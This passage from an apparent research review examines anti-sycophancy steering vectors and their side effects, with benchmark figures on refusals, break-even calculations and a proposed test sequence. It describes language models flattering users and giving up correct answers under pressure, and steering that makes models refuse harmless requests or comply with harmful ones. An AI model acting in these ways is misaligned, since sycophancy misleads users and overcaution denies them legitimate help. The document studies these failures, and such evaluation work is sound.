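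The loss was also closely related to the trait they were suppressing. A vector against hallucination makes a model less likely to state unfamiliar things, including newly learned facts. A vector against sycophancy could similarly stop a model from accepting valid corrections or agreeing with true claims. MMLU can't detect this because its questions don't include a user's opinion. Heitkoetter and colleagues found that a steered Llama 2 rejected nearly all correct answers, but they could detect this only because they had it judge answers that someone else proposed.

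MMLU is also unlikely to reveal damage that builds up over several paragraphs, because its questions usually need only a single letter as an answer. Its score is an average, so answers that steering spoils can be offset by answers that it corrects.

A fall in MMLU accuracy shows that steering has disturbed something unrelated to sycophancy, and the test takes little enough compute to run at every steering strength. An unchanged score means little unless the same test run also shows a change in sycophancy, because a vector too weak to reduce sycophancy would leave the score unchanged too.

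## Effects on refusals and other safety behaviour

Knowledge tests such as MMLU also don't measure changes in what a model refuses to do. Steering against sycophancy might make an assistant help with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program. A vector built to change one trait can easily change another, even when the two have no obvious connection.

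### How a sycophancy vector can change refusals

Researchers find a model's refusal direction in much the same way as a sycophancy vector. They average the activations on harmful requests and subtract the average on harmless ones. In Qwen2.5 7B, one such direction carries most of the refusal signal, as Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu found. Let r be this direction, scaled to length 1. The projection r · h then measures how far an activation h lies towards refusal, and adding αv changes it by

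α (v · r) = α |v| cos(v, r)

At the steered layer, a vector therefore leaves refusal alone only if it is at right angles to r.

Suppose activations have two coordinates, agreement and refusal, and the model refuses whenever the refusal coordinate is above zero. The refusal direction is (0, 1). A made-up sycophancy vector, (4, −3), has length 5 and a cosine of −0.6 with the refusal direction. The table shows the refusal coordinate for two requests.

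| Request | Unsteered | Vector subtracted (α = −0.5) | Vector added (α = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4, refuses | 5.5, refuses | −0.5, complies |
| Harmless | −1, complies | 0.5, refuses | −5.5, complies |

An operator who wants less sycophancy subtracts the vector, so the risk in this example is that the model will refuse harmless requests. If the vector pointed towards refusal, subtracting it would make the model more willing to help with harmful requests. Cosines in real models can be much smaller than 0.6, but a longer push can make up for this. A push of 20 units with a cosine of −0.1 still moves the refusal coordinate by 2.

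*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) found that CAA vectors towards sycophancy point against the refusal direction, and that in five of six models a vector's overlap with that direction closely tracked its effect on compliance with harmful requests. Removing the overlapping component typically reduced the effects by only 15 to 25%, so much of the influence on refusals seems to come from something other than this overlap.

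### Safety tests after preventative steering

Tang and colleagues tested whether preventative steering with persona vectors changes refusals. They built a sycophancy vector and a hallucination vector for each of three chat models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B. They fine-tuned each model on data that brings out the trait while steering it at one layer, and repeated this at strengths from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25. The strength multiplies the persona vector, so 0 means ordinary fine-tuning.

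Three benchmarks measured the safety of the finished models. HarmBench gives an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils, as judged by a trained classifier. StrongREJECT uses GPT-4o-mini to score each reply against a rubric. For the unsafe prompts in XSTest, GPT-4 labels each reply as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. On all three benchmarks, higher numbers mean a less safe model.

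The next table shows sycophancy results as steering strength rises from 0 to 3. One value is missing because Tang and colleagues show it only as a curve.

| Model | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | XSTest compliance | Sycophancy at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% to 11.9% | – | 8.5% to about 6.5% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20% to 14% | 17% to 5% | rises slightly | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48% to 48% | 67% to 61% | 42% to 59% | 76.4% |

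On every model, at least two benchmarks moved in opposite directions. An evaluator who used only HarmBench would conclude that steering made Llama less safe and Qwen2.5 7B safer, while one who used only XSTest would conclude the opposite.

Some of the disagreement is probably noise. The published HarmBench percentages fit a test set of 159 requests, so the 46% relative rise on Llama would mean that the model fulfilled 19 harmful requests instead of 13, a difference of about one standard error. If Tang and colleagues used all 200 of XSTest's unsafe prompts, the fall on that benchmark was from 17 prompts to 13, which could just as easily be chance.

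The XSTest result on Qwen2.5 14B is harder to dismiss. By the same arithmetic, the model complied with about 118 unsafe prompts instead of 84, a rise of more than three standard errors. Tang and colleagues describe the shifts under sycophancy steering as small, but this one isn't. The model was also still highly sycophantic at that steering strength. The XSTest and StrongREJECT results might differ here because a reply that agrees to help but contains nothing useful can count as compliance on XSTest and still get a low score on StrongREJECT.

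These standard errors account only for variation from the choice of prompts. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned each model once per setting and published no confidence intervals, so we don't know how much the refusal rates would vary across training runs with different random seeds.

### The hallucination vector and its training data

Preventative steering with the hallucination vector had a much larger effect. As the steering strength rose from 0 to 3, the HarmBench attack success rate fell from 61.0% to 22.0% on Llama, from 72.3% to 4.4% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 91.2% to 6.3% on Qwen2.5 14B. StrongREJECT scores also fell. Coherence and MMLU accuracy stayed fairly steady, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the change.

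Oddly, the vector changed refusals more than it changed hallucination. Most of the fall in attack success had happened by strength 1.25, where hallucination scores were still above 96% on every model. At strength 3, they ranged from 70.0 to 94.6%.

More steering did not always make the models safer. On Llama, the attack success rate was lowest, at 14.5%, with a steering strength of 2.25 and rose at higher strengths. Compliance with XSTest's unsafe prompts levelled off at about 25 to 30% on Qwen2.5 7B and 37 to 43% on Qwen2.5 14B, even though the rates on the other two benchmarks approached zero.

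The training data make these results hard to interpret. Even at strength 0, the models trained on hallucination data were far less safe than those trained on sycophancy data:

| Model | HarmBench after sycophancy data | HarmBench after hallucination data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48% | 91% |

Fine-tuning on the hallucination data therefore seems to weaken refusals by itself, and Tang and colleagues suggest that much of the steering effect may be to counteract this. The equation from the previous section, w + α = t, shows how steering could do so. If fitting the data requires a shift t along the vector, and that shift reduces refusals, then a model whose weights learn the shift loses some of its refusals. When the added vector supplies the shift instead, the model keeps refusals it would otherwise have lost.

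In that case, the hallucination vector protects a model from harmful training data but wouldn't necessarily make an ordinary model safer. Safety scores for the original chat models would help to settle this, but Tang and colleagues ran the benchmarks only on fine-tuned models. It would also help to apply the same steering while fine-tuning on harmless data, as Chen and Arditi did when they measured MMLU. Comparing the two traits directly is unfair because their starting points differ. Llama's attack success rate fell by 39 points under hallucination steering, but after fine-tuning on the sycophancy data it was only 8% even without steering.

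### Subtracting the vector instead

Tang and colleagues also subtracted the vectors during generation, at the same layers and strengths. This brought both traits below 6% on every model. Coherence stayed above 89% except on Llama with the hallucination vector at strength 3, where it fell to 40%. Preventative steering kept coherence steady but left much of the trait in place.

This doesn't show that subtraction is the better method, because its task was much easier. Tang and colleagues subtracted the vectors from the original chat models, which showed the traits at rates of only 4 to 34%, while the fine-tuned models that preventative steering had to correct started at 89 to 100%. A fairer comparison would subtract the vector from the fine-tuned models, although it may fit those models less well because it comes from the original model's activations.

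They also ran the safety benchmarks only for preventative steering, so their results don't show whether subtracting a sycophancy vector from a finished assistant changes its refusals. They used only the unsafe prompts from XSTest and left out the safe ones, which test whether a model refuses harmless requests, the error we would expect from the two-coordinate example.

### Sycophancy as a side effect of other vectors

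Steering towards some other goal can also make a model more sycophantic. For *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark first titled *SteeringControl*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters with five methods. They targeted refusal (which they weakened), two kinds of hallucination and two kinds of bias, then measured the effects on 18 datasets. For sycophancy, they used 110 DarkBench prompts, and GPT-4o judged whether each reply was even slightly dishonest in order to reinforce the user's existing views.

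Weakening refusals made the models significantly more sycophantic. It also made them worse at a related behaviour, trying to keep the user attached by posing as a friend. *SteeringSafety* groups these two with brand bias and with claims to be human-like, as "social behaviours", and summarises the side effects on a group by the root mean square of the changes:

E = √[(1/n) Σ (steered score − unsteered score)²]

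| Steered target | E for social behaviours, in points | Harmful share of E² | E for reasoning, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 12.9 | 99% | 0.9 |
| Hallucination | 4.2 | 62% | 1.1 |
| Bias | 3.7 | 67% | 0.8 |

Reasoning scores hardly changed, so an evaluator who checked only those would have missed the change in social behaviour. However, E is calculated from squared changes, which gives large changes extra weight. If one of the four social behaviours changed by 26 points and the others not at all, E would be 13, so the group's E doesn't show how much sycophancy itself changed.

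The measurements are also rough. The models wrote at most 64 tokens per reply, and agreement between GPT-4o and human raters on DarkBench is only moderately good (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Siu and colleagues advise treating these results as indicative trends.

They also tested two ways to limit side effects. The first was to discard settings that changed the model's next-word predictions too much on harmless instructions. For refusal and hallucination, removing this filter often more than doubled side effects. The second was conditional steering, which steers only when a trigger fires. It reduced side effects for most targets, but for bias the trigger fired too often because the test questions resembled ordinary instructions.

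Reducing one kind of hallucination, where the model contradicts a text it has been given, made Llama 3.1 8B more willing to comply with harmful requests, even with conditional steering. Tang and colleagues found the opposite on the same model with their hallucination vector. The two results don't contradict each other, because Tang and colleagues steered during training and defined hallucination differently. But the name of a vector's target evidently doesn't reliably predict its effect on safety.

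### Predicting side effects

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured side effects more broadly. They built vectors for 67 behaviours, from concision to detecting harmful intent, in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B, and kept the 47 to 52 per model that reliably changed the behaviour they targeted. They steered each model with each of its remaining vectors at five strengths, and a judge model scored every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. The 96 prompts included coding questions, angry complaints and borderline harmful requests.

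Between 33 and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the range of steering strengths that left the text intact. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so these side effects depend on the direction of the vector.

Steering made replies either more elaborate, with more initiative and explanation, or terser, and this single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in the effects. Many scores might therefore change at once when a vector has mainly made replies longer or shorter. But about half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged after Ong and colleagues removed this pattern.

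Side effects were often asymmetric. In 18 to 26% of pairs where each behaviour significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs. For example, steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. So we can't infer what a sycophancy vector does to refusals from the finding that weaker refusals come with more sycophancy.

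Cosine similarity can't capture this asymmetry, because it is the same in either order. It also describes only the steered layer. Suppose later layers subtract half of the agreement coordinate from the refusal coordinate. Adding (4, 0), which is at right angles to the refusal direction, would then lower refusal by 2, while a push along the refusal direction would leave agreement unchanged. Removing a vector's overlap with the refusal direction wouldn't prevent this drop in refusal.

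In Ong and colleagues' study, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, or 23% in the best of several adjusted versions. Similarity to the refusal direction predicted effects on refusal poorly, unlike in Li and colleagues' study. The prompts may explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues' clearest results came from prompts designed to get around refusals, whereas most of Ong and colleagues' prompts gave the model little reason to refuse. Either way, low cosine similarity to the refusal direction isn't good evidence that a sycophancy vector is safe.

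Ong and colleagues had more success predicting side effects when they accounted for the layers after the steered one. They used unsteered text to estimate how a change at the steered layer affects later layers, then used linear probes to calculate the expected effect on each behaviour. This method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease for 68 to 78% of the major side effects it flagged. An operator could use such forecasts to decide which safety tests to run first, but between a fifth and a third of them would be wrong about the direction of the change.

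## What a deployed anti-sycophancy vector would have to show

A vector is reliable enough for a particular use if it lowers sycophancy by a worthwhile amount on average and the share of replies it makes worse stays below a limit. The operator has to decide what amount is worthwhile and set the limit before steering a real assistant. The limit should hold within each important group of inputs, such as disputed facts or messages from people in distress, because a vector that passes overall could still fail badly in a small group.

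A small test can't show that a vector rarely makes replies more sycophantic. In Yang and colleagues' free-text test, subtracting the vector from OLMo 3 made none of 20 replies more sycophantic, but a vector that made 14% of replies more sycophantic would produce the same result about one time in twenty. If a test of n replies has no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 replies without a failure in every group that matters. Since rewording alone can change a judge's score, the operator should also sample the unsteered model twice and count how many replies the judge scores as more sycophantic in the second run.

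### Four uses

Always-on steering changes every reply, including those that were already fine, so it needs the strongest evidence that the vector does not affect warranted agreement, knowledge or refusals.

When a detector triggers the steering, the vector affects fewer replies. The operator has to test the detector and vector together, because the detector determines which users get steered replies, and those users may be unusually insistent or upset.

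An operator who steers during training has to test the finished model, ideally over several training runs, because side effects are then part of the weights and setting α to zero can't remove them. The choice of vector also matters. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compared three ways of building the sycophancy vector it uses to shape training. The vector that steered most effectively and kept the text most coherent came from replies with an added opening, such as an apology or a plain statement of disagreement, so it may partly control those stock phrases.

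A vector used only as a monitor needs to detect sycophancy but not control it. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* gives the example that a highly active sycophancy vector may mean the user isn't getting a straight answer. But the reading can also reflect style. When Yang and colleagues scored preference-training data along their sycophancy direction, they warned that human-written replies score at a different overall level because of their style, and that the difference within a pair of replies is the cleaner measure. A monitor in a product usually sees one reply at a time, so it usually can't make that comparison.

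### When always-on steering breaks even

Whether always-on steering helps depends on how often users are right. Consider only exchanges in which the user makes a claim that the model could accept or reject. Let p be the share in which the user is right, b the drop in sycophantic agreement and h the drop in warranted agreement. If both errors are equally bad, steering does more good than harm when

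(1 − p) b > p h, which means p < b / (b + h)

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, steering at a strength of 1 lowered sycophantic agreement from 93% to 33% and left agreement with true statements at 78%. If agreement with true statements started at about 96%, it fell by 18 points, while sycophantic agreement fell by 60. At those rates, steering would spoil more replies than it corrected if users were right more than about 77% of the time. For example, if users were right in 900 of 1,000 exchanges, steering would correct 60 replies and spoil 162.

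The starting figure of 96% seems to leave out the statement about dinosaurs. With all six true statements it would be 89%, which would reduce the loss to 11 points and raise the break-even point to 85%. The smaller test of different prompts, also at strength 1, gives very different answers:

| Rates used | Sycophantic agreement removed | Warranted agreement lost | Break-even share of users who are right |
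|---|---|---|---|
| Strength sweep, baseline of 96% | 60 points | 18 points | 77% |
| Strength sweep, baseline of 89% | 60 points | 11 points | 85% |
| Casual prompt | 52 points | 3 points | 94% |
| Neutral prompt | 5 points | 30 points | 14% |
| Expert prompt | 0 points | 7 points | 0% |

The vector had no measured benefit under the expert prompt, so always-on steering does harm if users are sometimes right. Each of the last three rows is based on only 30 answers about true statements, but the prompt clearly matters more than the choice of baseline.

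The example also assumes that sycophancy on Buchan's topics resembles sycophancy about false claims. Six of the seven sycophantic topics were matters of taste, such as tea against coffee, and agreeing on those does little harm. The unsteered model almost never agreed with plainly false statements, so steering had almost no sycophancy to remove there. If a model accepted users' mistakes half as often as it agreed on matters of taste, and steering removed the same proportion, b would be 30 points and the break-even point would fall from 77% to about 63%.

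The break-even threshold also moves when one error is worse than the other. If rejecting a true claim is k times as bad as accepting a false one, the threshold is b / (b + kh). With b = 60 and h = 18, it falls to 53% when rejecting a true claim is three times as bad, and rises to 91% when accepting a false one is three times as bad.

The same vector can be worth using if a detector decides when to apply it. The hypothetical detector from earlier correctly flags 45 of 50 sycophantic cases in 1,000 messages and wrongly flags 48 others. If steering corrects 60% of the sycophantic replies it reaches and spoils 18% of the rest, always-on steering would correct 30 replies and spoil 171, while steering only the flagged cases would correct 27 and spoil about nine. In practice, it might spoil more than nine, because replies to the wrongly flagged messages might be easier to spoil than average.

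### The tests, in order

The operator should set the pass marks first and run the tests that take little time and compute early, so that a bad vector fails before anyone runs long conversations.

1. **Held-out questions.** Build the vector and choose its layer and strength on one set of questions, then test it on others. Keep all conversations about the same question on one side of the split, since they share most of their text. This catches overfitting.
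2. **Shuffled labels.** Rebuild the vector with the labels shuffled and repeat the whole procedure. This catches a method that finds a "sycophancy direction" in noise.
3. **Random directions.** Apply many random vectors of the same length at the same positions. This catches effects that any push would produce, as seems to have happened in part on Qwen 3 32B.
4. **Reversed inputs.** Count the replies that become more sycophantic, separately for each group of inputs. This catches reversals that a good average hides.
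5. **Both stances.** Have users defend true claims as firmly as false ones. This catches a vector that makes the model disagree with everything.
6. **Several prompt framings.** Use the product's own system prompt, a neutral one and one that invites flattery. This catches a vector that works only in the setting where its builder recorded the activations.
7. **Free text and long conversations.** Compare whole replies, then run conversations of 20 or more turns with and without steering. This catches effects on answer letters that don't carry over to prose, as well as damage that builds up.
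8. **A strength sweep.** Repeat the behavioural tests at strengths above and below the planned one. This catches a usable range that is too narrow or doesn't exist. At strength 4, for example, fewer than 68% of the replies in Buchan's test were still valid.
9. **Knowledge and refusals.** Test exam questions, harmful requests and harmless requests that sound harmful. This catches damage to behaviour that has nothing to do with sycophancy.

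If the operator changes the strength because of the sweep, the new setting needs a final test on unused questions. An operator who uses the vector only as a monitor can skip the tests of steered replies but still has to measure false alarms and missed cases under different prompts and in long conversations.

The scoring needs its own check. In Aamir and Bin Adil's first run, a program counted every "INCORRECT" verdict as correct, because the word contains "CORRECT". They noticed because a 1.5-billion-parameter model appeared to answer every trivia question correctly. They also found that searching replies for the right answer missed cases where the models gave in, because a reply such as "it's not Mars, it's Venus" still contains the right answer, "Mars". The search underestimated how often the models gave in, by 18 points on one model and 24 on the other.

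### An emotional-support assistant

Suppose a company wants an assistant that comforts people without endorsing everything they plan to do. A man writes that his sister forgot his birthday, that he feels worthless, and that he has decided never to speak to her again. In a second version, he is just as hurt, but he has decided to stop lending her money after she failed to repay him three times. A good reply would be kind in both cases, but it would question the first decision and support the second.

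The held-out questions should be pairs of messages like these, and judges should rate warmth and endorsement separately, as in the earlier example of the grieving user. A vector that made the assistant question both decisions, or reply coldly to both, would fail even if its sycophancy score improved.

The test also has to include emotional pressure. In Aamir and Bin Adil's study, Llama 3.2 1B gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 52.4% of cases when the user said the answer was upsetting, and in 37.8% when the user expressed plain doubt. Qwen2.5 1.5B showed the opposite pattern, with 37.7% when the user was upset and 49.7% under plain doubt. A company that tested only plain doubt, or relied on results from another model, could badly misjudge how its assistant responds to distress.

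Steering could also replace open flattery with vagueness. *Beacon* (Pandey, Puniya and colleagues, 2025) had models choose the better of two replies, one principled and one sycophantic. On 45 held-out items, steering Qwen2.5 7B away from sycophancy raised its accuracy from 67% to about 76%, which implies that its errors fell from 15 to 11. That difference could easily be chance. Errors that favoured an emotionally reassuring reply fell from seven to two, but errors that favoured a hedged reply rose from four to seven. In one of the study's examples of hedging, an exhausted employee asks if working late every night is really the only way to show commitment. The sycophantic reply finds some truth in that idea and suggests a middle ground. A judge that checks only for gushing would miss such a reply from a support assistant.

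The company's refusal tests should include harmless questions that people in distress are likely to ask, such as what to do about a missed dose of an antidepressant. A vector that pushed the model towards refusal could leave these people without help.

The harm from each of the two errors also varies from one message to the next. Encouraging someone to stop taking medication is much worse than failing to praise a sensible decision. But telling someone that a well-founded fear of a violent partner is exaggerated could be worse than most flattery. Steering at the same strength in every conversation can't account for these differences. Apparently no published work has tested standard sycophancy vectors on conversations of this kind, so always-on steering would be hard to justify here. It would be safer to first try a monitor that flags conversations for a second check.

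### Compared with a system prompt and fine-tuning

| | System prompt | Steering vector | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator needs | permission to add text | access to activations, contrasting examples | access to training, usually labelled examples |
| How to adjust it | reword the prompt | change α | train again |
| How to undo it | delete the text | set α to zero | restore the earlier weights |
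| Cost while running | extra text to process | one addition per token at each steered layer | usually none |

An operator can undo fine-tuning done with LoRA, a common method, by removing the small set of additional weights it trains.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of results, covering 23 methods on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. The aim was to make replies express one of 500 general concepts, and a judge scored each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The table shows changes from the unmodified 2-billion-parameter model on English prompts.

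| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Mean-difference vector, as in CAA | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Trained vector with varying strength | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

The mean-difference vector had a third of the prompt's effect and did more damage. Its effect stayed the same with prompts in four other languages, but the losses of relevance and fluency more than doubled, to 0.61 and 0.58. Trained vectors did better, but no steering method on either model had a stronger effect than prompting without also having greater side effects overall.

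These results may not carry over fully to sycophancy, because adding a concept to a reply is a different task from suppressing a habit. Yang, Jiang and colleagues also steered both models at layer 20 to match earlier work on other methods, and that layer may not suit mean-difference vectors. But *AxBench* (2025), an earlier benchmark, found that prompting and fine-tuning beat all but one steering method on average. That method did about as well as prompting on the smaller Gemma 2 model but much worse than prompting on the larger one, where prompting worked much better. Prompting's lead might be larger still in the much bigger models behind commercial assistants, though two model sizes are weak evidence for a trend.

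The direct comparison on sycophancy is more favourable to steering. Llama 3.2 3B abandoned correct answers less often with Genadi and colleagues' attention-head steering than with their system prompt. Yet its accuracy after pushback was almost the same, 49.3% with steering and 48.2% with the prompt, because the prompt had also improved its first answers. The difference was larger on Gemma-3 4B, at 53.6% with steering and 48.1% with the prompt. Steering in the residual stream, where most sycophancy vectors act, gave lower accuracy after pushback than the prompt on both models.

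Prompts can do harm too. Pandey and colleagues wrote a prompt for each of twelve models to counter its typical errors, and accuracy fell in six of them, including Gemma 2 27B, which dropped from 93% to 61%. They conclude that prompting is brittle and steering more promising, but they steered only Qwen2.5 7B, which wasn't among the twelve. Their prompts were also unusually forceful. One example of the approach is an instruction to ignore all user sentiment, which could easily distort the model's judgement. An operator should run the same behavioural tests on a new system prompt as on a vector.

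Fine-tuning often requires known right answers. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) compares its own method, which doesn't need such labels, with three earlier methods that do, all trained on the same 800 items. Eight hundred labelled facts are easy to collect, but an emotional-support company would have to decide how best to reply to each message. It would face the same problem when building a vector from labelled pairs. No published study seems to compare a prompt, a vector and fine-tuning for sycophancy on one model and also test whether the model agrees with users who are right.

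### What developers disclose

Companies have disclosed research on sycophancy vectors and possible uses for them, but this doesn't show that any product uses one. Anthropic writes that monitoring persona vectors "could allow model developers or users to intervene" when a model drifts towards a dangerous trait. *Persona vectors*, the researchers' summary, reports that the vectors can track changes in an assistant's personality during deployment and control such changes during training. The tests used open models, including Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, according to the news site The Decoder.

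A company could still add a vector to its assistant without announcing it, and users couldn't tell directly because they can't see the activations. For outsiders to judge whether the vector was helping, the company would need to publish at least its strength, any trigger, and test results for cases where the user is right.

### The case for and against deployment

Supporters of deployment can point out that doing nothing also has a downside when a model sides with users as often as Qwen 3 32B does. In Kelkar and colleagues' study, the reductions from the three critical role vectors were statistically significant in every test run on both models. An operator could add such a vector without retraining, start at a low strength and remove it as soon as problems appeared. Unlike a system prompt, a vector isn't text, so a user can't argue with it or ask the model to ignore it.

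Nguyen and colleagues' results from thirty settings support this case less than they seem to. Sycophancy fell most where it had been highest (a correlation of 0.75), but almost any intervention that left every setting with a similar rate of sycophancy would produce that correlation, even if it only made the models guess.

The most convincing evidence for deployment comes from a medical assistant that Tripathi and colleagues steered with two detectors. The right answers were in the patient's record. A company with a similarly narrow product could check steered replies against its own records and might have good reason to run a limited trial.

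The case against always-on steering is much stronger for a general assistant. Users are often right, the answer often isn't on record, and the break-even point for one vector ranged from 0% to 94% depending on the prompt. No published sycophancy vector seems to have passed all nine tests. An operator who can add a vector can also write a system prompt, which is easier to try and did better than the usual kind of vector in the available comparisons. To be worth the added risk, always-on steering would therefore have to do better than a well-tested prompt on the same model, both when users are right and when they are wrong.
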